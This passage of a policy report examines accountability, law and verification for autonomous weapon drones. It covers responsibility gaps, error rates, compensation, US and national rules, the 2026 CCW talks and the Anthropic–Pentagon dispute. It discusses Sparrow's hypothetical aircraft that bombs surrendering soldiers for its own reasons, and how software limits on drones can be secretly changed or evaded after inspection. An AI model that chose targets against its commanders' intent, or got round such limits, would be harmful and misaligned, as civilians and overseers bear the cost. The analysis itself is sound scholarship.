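3. The programmer isn't responsible if the buyers knew about the weapon's limits, or if it made choices that the programmer could neither predict nor control.
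4. The commander isn't responsible if the weapon really chose its own targets.
5. The machine isn't responsible because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

Sparrow's main example is an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding them would be a burden. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing artillery, where the commander knows that shells can land in the wrong place and takes responsibility for that risk by firing. A recognition model that confuses pipes with rocket tubes is much closer to a stray shell than to that aircraft, so Sparrow's argument doesn't clearly leave a gap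 in responsibility in the convoy case.

### Does the gap exist?

The artillery comparison suggests a simple reply to both philosophers: responsibility lies in the decision to deploy the weapon. The commander didn't choose the convoy but did choose the area, the time and the type of target, and accepted some risk of a mistake. The commander is therefore answerable for those choices, but not necessarily to blame for the deaths. A commander who took a small, reasonable risk may owe the families an explanation without deserving punishment.

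**Ordinary weapons also leave gaps in responsibility.** Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, gives the example of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who fired it is not a criminal. Heller argues that gaps from autonomous weapons should worry people only if they are larger than those human soldiers leave. Ordinary mistakes are common. Crootof (2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

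Bo accepts that these gaps exist but doesn't think armies should treat them as inevitable. She also objects that nobody has reliable figures on human error to compare with the machines' error rates, and that the two kinds of error are often linked. For example, a person chooses the training pictures, software labels a truck, and another person trusts the label. Heller's point still rebuts the argument for banning autonomous weapons merely because an honest mistake could go unpunished, but it doesn't show that the gap would stay the same size if mistakes became easier to make and harder to trace.

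**Several people can share the blame for an attack.** In the convoy case, the developer chose poor test pictures, the official didn't ask for better ones, and the commander accepted a model with little evidence that it could recognise civilian vehicles. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research in which ordinary people also spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI. But sharing blame can also let everyone escape it. Hathaway and Khan describe how the person who prepares a target can blame pressure from the commander, while the commander blames bad intelligence. An army can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand who must carry out each check, so that a particular person is responsible if a check is missed.

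**Someone can accept blame in advance.** In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a sufficiently senior person agrees to answer for whatever the machines do. Because that person consents, the arrangement partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness. A general who had signed might also insist on seeing test results before the drones flew. But signing doesn't mean the general had the intent that a war crime requires, so the penalty would have to be something like resignation or dismissal. The agreement would also mean little if the general kept the job after every mistake.

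Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the central moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, rather than who is responsible for its mistakes. On this view, it matters that drones spare an army's own pilots while civilians may be mistaken for targets. If drones also make those civilians safer than piloted aircraft would, using them is much easier to defend.

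### Blaming the nearest person

When a system fails, investigators may blame its operator, even if that person could have done little to prevent the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She found that pilots remained responsible for their flights even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

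Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard, shows how a machine can help cause a human mistake. Crootof (2016) describes how the stall alarm went silent when the severity of the stall exceeded the alarm's limits, then sounded again whenever the pilot did the right thing. Blaming the crash on "pilot error" would be accurate but badly incomplete, because the alarm's behavior contributed to the error.

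In the convoy case, the operator is the easiest person to blame because the log records the operator's name and the exact time of the launch command, but doesn't show that the official never asked for tests with farm trucks. Better records could make this unfairness worse if they covered only the last few minutes before a launch. Investigators would also need the test plans, the purchase decision and any earlier reports of the flaw.

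After the Minab school strike, an internal American report denied that technology had caused the misidentification and called it a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime", according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. The article expresses doubt that investigators can separate human error so neatly from software that influences how people process intelligence. The phrase also doesn't identify who made the error. It could be whoever reviewed the target that day or the people who, years earlier, left an analyst's warning in a separate system.

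Blaming the AI can be just as convenient. Crootof (2026) argues that doing so would divert attention from the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets. The army in the convoy case could likewise say that "the algorithm" had failed, replace the model, and leave the army's testing rules unchanged.

### When an army knows the error rate

In the convoy case, nobody knew about the flaw. But an army that tests its drones will learn roughly how often they attack the wrong target, and may decide to use them anyway. Suppose it knows that one launch in 1,000 leads to a wrongful attack, and that the errors are independent.

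| Drones launched | Wrongful attacks expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

Each drone launch carries the same risk of a wrongful attack. A commander who launches 50 drones can reasonably expect none, but a defence minister who approves 10,000 launches can be almost certain that there will be several.

The minister accepts that civilians will die, which seems to meet the ICRC's description of recklessness. It even resembles the Rome Statute's stricter test of knowing that something will happen in the ordinary course of events. However, the crime of attacking civilians also requires someone to direct an attack at them, and nobody directed any of the 10,000 drones at civilians. If a known error rate were enough for guilt, any minister who bought artillery for a long war could be guilty too. A court would probably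 want evidence of a more specific danger.

Commanders may lawfully accept some expected harm to civilians, but they judge proportionality separately for each attack. If one launch in 1,000 leads to a wrongful attack, and such an attack kills three people on average, the expected harm per launch is 0.003 deaths. Destroying almost any rocket launcher would justify that risk. Repeated across 10,000 launches, the same decision leads to about 30 deaths, and no rule clearly requires anyone to weigh the total. Proportionality also fits these cases badly because it normally concerns civilians near a military target, whereas these drones attack civilians by mistake.

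The duty to take precautions is a better guide. Suppose retraining the model with pictures of farm vehicles would cost $100,000 and halve the error rate. Across 10,000 drones, that would come to $10 per drone and save about 15 lives, so an army could hardly claim that the retraining wasn't feasible. If the only improvement left were a $5,000 sensor on each $500 drone, the army would have a much better argument for going without it. The same error rate can therefore be lawful for one army and unlawful for another that has ignored a cheap remedy.

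Bo finds no agreement among states on what error rate would make an autonomous weapon unlawful in itself, and asks whether the threshold should be 50 percent or 70 percent. Both are far above one in 1,000, so the law gives little guidance on the error rates that armies are likely to advertise.

An average can also hide a much higher risk in particular situations. If only one flight in 300 passes a truck carrying pipes, and the drone attacks such trucks three times in ten, the average is still one wrongful attack in 1,000 launches. But a commander who knows about the flaw and sends a drone down a road where such a truck is about to pass is taking a 30 percent risk, and can't use the average as an excuse. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* suggests that deliberately using a system with known flaws could imply a form of indirect intent to attack civilians. This argument is most convincing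 when the army knows which vehicles the system gets wrong and where they will be.

Matthias dismissed statistics as a way to settle responsibility, because a good average doesn't guarantee that a machine will work in a particular case. He is right that the convoy families can't learn from a low error rate why their relatives died. But the rate does help show what the minister knowingly accepted, and a detailed breakdown of the errors can identify problems the minister should have fixed.

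### Paying without proof of intent

Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious violations of international humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted intentionally, recklessly or carelessly. This standard, called strict liability, already applies to some useful but risky activities, such as keeping a dangerous animal. Crootof calls the violations "war torts", after tort law, which compensates people for injuries.

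She argues that the state should pay because it chooses the weapons, can insist on better ones, and has enough money to compensate the victims. She adds that families would struggle to prove exactly who had been careless with a complicated weapon, and a rule requiring such proof would leave them uncompensated whenever they failed. Under strict liability, the convoy families would have to show that the state's drones had carried out an attack serious enough to qualify, but not what anyone had been thinking.

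Existing practice offers some support for a duty to compensate victims. The United States voluntarily paid about $32 million to injured civilians and the families of those killed in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Its Foreign Claims Act also provides for payments to people whom its forces harm abroad, but it excludes harm from combat. Crootof suggests that states might more readily accept a duty to pay if it carried no accusation of a crime.

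The effect on safety would depend on the size of the payment. At $100,000 per death, an army that expected 30 deaths from 10,000 launches would pay $3 million, or $300 for each $500 drone. Halving the error rate would save it $1.5 million, far more than the $100,000 retraining programme would cost. At $2,500 per death, the same improvement would save only $37,500, so the army would have no financial reason to make it and could treat civilian deaths as a minor running cost.

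A rule that made armies pay for mistaken strikes by autonomous drones, but not for mistakes by human pilots, could also lead them to use pilots even where drones made fewer errors. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) avoids this problem by proposing a wider system for civilian harm in war, including harm from lawful attacks. That would be fairer to victims, who suffer just as much from a pilot's mistake. But it would be much more expensive, and states that dislike paying for unlawful attacks are unlikely to agree to pay for lawful ones as well.

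### Blame, explanation and compensation

The United States compensated the families of those killed by the USS Vincennes but never admitted fault or publicly punished anyone. After the Kunduz attack, the military punished people without calling the attack a crime. In the convoy case, investigators could give a full explanation even if nobody deserved prison.

The families may still feel that money and an explanation aren't enough. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that punishment gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned, and helps avoid collective blame. This is a good reason to prosecute the guilty, but it can't justify convicting an operator who did nothing wrong.

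An explanation has to reach the right people. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of humans and drone swarms, distinguishes being able to explain a decision from explaining it to the public. The Pentagon might know a great deal about why missiles hit the school in Minab, but members of Congress were still demanding its findings in July 2026 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The convoy families would be in the same position if the army kept the recovered images and logs secret.

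*Crisis Governance at the Joints* also describes a gap in "active responsibility", which arises when nobody has enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. An army can close much of this gap by making one officer responsible for testing the recognition model on civilian vehicles and giving that officer the authority to ground every drone that carries it. After the attack on the convoy, that officer could stop further launches while lawyers were still determining who was to blame.

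## Rules set by states, armed forces and AI suppliers

An officer needs legal authority to take a faulty recognition model out of use. For now that authority has to come from national rules, because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Armies, diplomats and software companies have written or proposed limits. Most of these limits suit a weapon that stays the same after an army buys it, but a cheap drone may get new software every few weeks.

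### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. The treaty doesn't prescribe a method, and a state may keep the result secret.

Reviewers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a particular military objective. For a swarm that picks its own targets, the answer depends on where it flies. Software that identifies most targets correctly in an armoured column can be mostly wrong in a town. A useful review would therefore approve the drone only for specified targets and surroundings, and at a specified confidence threshold.

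Article 36 also doesn't specify how much a weapon has to change before it counts as new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to review modified weapons too, but cheap drones change so often that this could overwhelm the lawyers. If requirements change every 45 days, as Burkardt told manufacturers, a drone would go through about eight versions a year. The 23 designs in the second Drone Dominance trial would need about 184 reviews a year. At two weeks each, that is full-time work for about eight legal teams.

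The size of a software update is a poor guide to whether reviewers can skip it. Lowering the confidence threshold changes one number but can make a drone attack far more civilian vehicles, while a new battery display may take thousands of lines of code and have no effect on targeting.

The lawyers would do better to state the conditions under which their approval stays valid. They might require that the target types stay the same and that the model wrongly flag less than a set share of the civilian vehicles in a standard collection of test pictures. Engineers could rerun that test overnight and send the update back to the lawyers only if it failed. Developers would soon learn to pass a test they had seen, so the army would have to keep the pictures from them and replace some regularly.

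### What the American directive requires

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but its own rules require legal reviews. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop", though many people assume that it requires a person to approve every strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that Pentagon policy had never used the phrase. A commander who sets the area, the hours and the type of target might well meet the "appropriate" standard.

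The vague wording makes some sense, because one policy has to cover both a ship's gun that must fire within seconds and a drone that searches for an hour. But the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objects that neither the 2012 directive nor its 2023 replacement makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate. A programme office that wants to field a swarm quickly can therefore argue that a low level is enough.

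The Pentagon must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. A drone cut off by jamming couldn't receive that input, so it would have to stop.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and notes that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk.

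In the United States, autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior defense officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief for development and the acquisition chief for fielding. Before approving fielding, the officials must confirm that the military has finished a legal review, that trained operators can understand the controls, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

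Many drones don't need this senior review:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way through an optical fibre | Probably not | The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually |
| Drone that follows a vehicle a person has picked | No | It counts as semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an added mode for choosing its own targets | Yes | One intended autonomous mode is enough |
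| Supervised interceptors that defend a staffed base against a mass drone attack | No | The directive exempts local defence against objects |
| Swarm that searches an area for any rocket launcher | Yes | A type of target isn't a "specific target group" |

The third row matters because Auterion's chief executive says the company's technology can already run the whole process without a person. American commanders would need specific approval before they could lawfully use a weapon in that way or modify it to do so.

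The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets to staff who then choose how to attack them. The directive would therefore have done little to prevent the strike on the school in Minab.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. A new enemy jammer could therefore trigger a review even if the software had not changed. But the directive gives no test for "substantially", and the people who want an update have an incentive to call it minor. Lesser changes still require tests of critical safety features and, where they modify the weapon, a legal review.

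The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The Harvard clinic calls this a loophole and criticises the lack of transparency. A waiver could save lives if an army needed a better defence against drones within days, but it would be harder to justify for 200,000 attack drones that the Pentagon has planned for years to buy.

### A new directive or a new law?

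On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update its 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Oliverio still described the 2023 directive as the current rule in a 16 September article on the congressional hearing, which suggests that the Pentagon had not published a replacement.

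Days after Trump's order in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its draft of the annual defence bill, which would write the directive's review process into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A president could not then remove the process by memorandum. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

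O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment, which contributed to this text, would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain". That claim seems too strong, because the directive the amendment would codify allows weapons that choose their own targets. Kelly voted against the bill for other reasons, including its cost of $1.15 trillion.

Some of the committee's additions would affect cheap swarms more than the directive does. They would require weapons to have a way for people to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that enables manual control. A drone with no antenna, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, could not meet these requirements. It is less clear whether a drone would meet them if people could control it at takeoff but jamming later cut its radio link.

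The draft would also require records of target-selection data and logic. A one-way drone would have to transmit the data before impact, which jamming may prevent. Nobody can read the logic from a recognition model, so the nearest practical equivalent is to keep a copy of each software version.

Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would presumably include the incident in the Swarm Forge trial when commanders refused to attack the white pickups. The draft assigns much of the checking to the Pentagon's independent testing office, but the administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

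The committee's approval did not make any of this law. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

### Ukraine, Russia, China and Britain

Ukraine officially prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target and says it doesn't field weapons that can select and attack targets without people, according to Small Wars Journal. Taken literally, the prohibition would cover terminal guidance, which Ukrainian forces use widely, so it makes more sense as a ban on letting software choose the target. Even under that reading, a drone that can recognise vehicles may need only a change of settings to violate the ban, and Kokhanovskyy says ten drones did so in 2024.

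Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Jurist cites a paper in which Moscow argued that the CCW talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. This position sets no specific limit on what a drone may select on its own. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia drone, Russia could argue that using such software is generally lawful, but it would still have to explain why people sent the drone to a petrol station.

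China has proposed a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the CCW experts, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their own abilities in use. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost no cheap drones. Even a drone that nobody can recall would be allowed if its recognition model stays fixed after launch, because it wouldn't learn in use.

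Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits in advance. A British commander could therefore launch a swarm into a defined area without approving each strike, provided the commander knew enough about the area and the software. Like the American standard, the policy depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

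### The Geneva conference

The CCW's 128 member states could have agreed on firmer rules at their review conference in Geneva, which ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

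*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was reduced during the negotiations. By Thursday evening, diplomats had bracketed all the operative parts as disputed. On Friday they tried a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two in the morning they considered a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 both phrases were out of the text, and the final mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

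The expert group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The current decision therefore sets no new limit on any drone, and any member, including Russia and the United States, can still veto a binding protocol.

Jurist reports that the United States objected because it preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

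Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly led the push for a protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. This count is good evidence that most governments would accept talks, but weaker evidence that they agree on what to prohibit, since a state can be open to negotiating and still reject the result.

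People disagreed about whether the outcome was progress. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the outcome "an empty agreement". The mandate keeps the talks going and directs the experts to draft an instrument, but in the two years before they finish, a drone's requirements would change about 16 times, at one change every 45 days.

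Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments did this in 1997, when they could not get a landmine ban through the CCW and made their own treaty, and again in 2008 for cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, so a treaty among willing states may also lose members when they most want the weapon.

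### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of new rules argue that states wrote the laws of war for human decisions, such as a soldier looking at someone and judging whether they are a civilian or a fighter. If a machine makes the last check, they say, the law should specify what people must do beforehand and which targets a machine may never select. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, argues that armies are already using the technology and that delay puts civilians at risk.

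Supporters of existing law reply that its duties apply to every weapon, so an attack on civilians is unlawful whether a rifleman, a pilot or a swarm carries it out. American diplomats have argued for years that better sensors and guidance can reduce civilian harm, so a broad ban might prohibit weapons that would have spared people. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, argues that adversaries may ignore or get round a total ban, and prefers international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability.

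The argument that existing law is sufficient holds up well for deliberate crimes. Russian drone pilots around Kherson attacked people they could see were civilians, which is already illegal without a new treaty. The argument is weaker when a commander wants to send 50 drones into an area for two hours. The commander must take feasible precautions, but no rule specifies how long the approval may last, how recent the surveillance must be, or how many errors the software may make. Two careful lawyers could give very different answers to these questions.

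Mako's standards could provide some of those answers without a treaty. An army could ignore them more easily than a treaty, but Russia and the United States might accept them sooner. The instrument that the experts are to draft could also combine the two approaches, with binding duties and technical standards that states revise as the software changes.

### When a supplier sets the limits

A company can also restrict how an army uses its software, and one attempt led to a court case. Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the Pentagon under contracts that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

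Chief executive Dario Amodei refused the day before. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls partly autonomous weapons vital and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. His objection is that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger both American troops and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but wrote that it had not accepted. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was still willing to negotiate.

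The statement gives no error rates. The published evidence on drones broadly supports it, since no public test has shown that any system rarely attacks the wrong target. But most of that evidence is about small recognition models, which are very different from Claude, and nobody has published a test of a large language model in charge of armed drones. The claim is therefore more a reasonable caution than a measured result. It refers to the models of February 2026, so a later model would need its own test.

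The Pentagon replied that it could not depend on a supplier that had a say in how it used a product. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an AI news site's account of the later court ruling, summarises a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited the company's refusal, its ability to change the model's safeguards and numerical weights, and an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. He wrote that these raised concern that Anthropic might disable the software.

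Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch" and suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei also said in his statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, though according to media reports in the court record, the company raised concerns about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The Pentagon threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory. The two measures do conflict, but the worry behind them is consistent, because the more an army depends on a product, the more it has to fear from losing it.

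On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion by 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that the law covers a supplier who manipulates a product to deny a function, even with good intentions. The majority gave little weight to the lack of a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was meant for subversive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

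The exclusion stands for now, but the dispute isn't over. In August a California court had set aside a separate designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

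Limits set by AI suppliers would affect cheap swarms less than the publicity suggests. A company could stop its language model from turning a commander's order into an attack plan, but a simple autonomous drone needs only a freely available recognition model on a cheap computer, and the company couldn't stop a manufacturer from installing one. An army can also switch suppliers, although Henderson warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the government's terms or risk being blacklisted.

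A deeper objection to relying on companies is that voters can't remove a chief executive, and a firm that sets a careful limit this year may drop it when it needs the revenue. But a supplier often understands its software's weaknesses better than the buyer does. A contract could require the supplier to disclose test results and known faults before each update, which would give the buyer that knowledge without giving the supplier a veto.

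### Could anyone verify the limits?

The proposals states will discuss in 2027 and 2028 include a ban on targeting people, record-keeping requirements, and limits on where, when and how widely armies use autonomous weapons. Cheap swarms make compliance with each of these harder to check, because an army can change a drone's behaviour without changing anything an inspector can see.

**A ban on targeting people** is the clearest rule. It would prohibit the weapons that software is worst at guiding. It would not have saved the 14 people in the convoy example, because the drones that killed them were attacking trucks. States would also have to decide whether a truck full of soldiers counts as an object or as people.

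Inspectors would have trouble confirming compliance even if they could examine the drone and its code. A drone needs to recognise people to avoid them, and the same recognition model can be used to attack them. Only a very small part of the software determines which of the two the drone does. An army could remove the "person" label from the model, but then the drone would not detect a family beside a rocket launcher.

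**Limits on area and time** reduce the number of civilians a drone passes. Software normally enforces them, so an update can lift them. Hardware, such as a battery, can set an outer limit that is harder to change and that inspectors could measure, but it is far looser than the limit a careful commander would set. A small drone that flies for 20 minutes at 90 kilometres an hour can reach a point 30 kilometres away, which gives it an area 900 times that of a circle with a one-kilometre radius. Such a limit would hardly restrict a Shahed, which can fly 2,000 kilometres.

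**Limits on the number of drones** are easier for outsiders to check, because a defender's radar can count the drones that arrive. But radar can't show which drones chose their own targets, or whether 100 drones are one attack or two attacks of 50. A limit of 50 per attack would mainly restrict how many drones a shared flaw could send to the wrong targets at once. It would do little to reduce the total harm, which depends on the number of launches.

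**Audits** could show what software the drones carry on a given day. Suppose an army stores 10,000 drones and has secretly loaded forbidden software on 5 percent of them. If inspectors choose 59 drones at random and compare their software with an approved copy, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one drone with the forbidden software. But if loading new software takes a minute per drone, 20 soldiers could change all 10,000 in a little over eight hours once the inspectors had left.

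Designers could fit drones with a chip that accepts a software update only if an inspector has digitally signed it. An army at war is unlikely to let a foreign inspector delay its response to a new jammer, and it could build other drones without the chip. The code on captured drones can be checked after the fact, as it was in Zaporizhzhia, where it was unencrypted, but armies will probably encrypt their code in future.

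A treaty with weak verification is likely to achieve less, but it can still be useful. Most duties in the laws of war are not checked by inspectors. States banned blinding laser weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1995 without any inspections, and armies have largely kept to the ban. But states gave up much less with those lasers than they would by banning drones that can finish an attack despite jamming.

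National audits avoid some of these problems because a government can give its own inspectors access to source code, secret test images and combat records that it would never show a rival. Those inspectors could also hold the digital key for updates and release each new version only after it passed the test on civilian vehicles. An urgent fix to the navigation software might be approved in an hour, while a change to the list of targets would need legal review.
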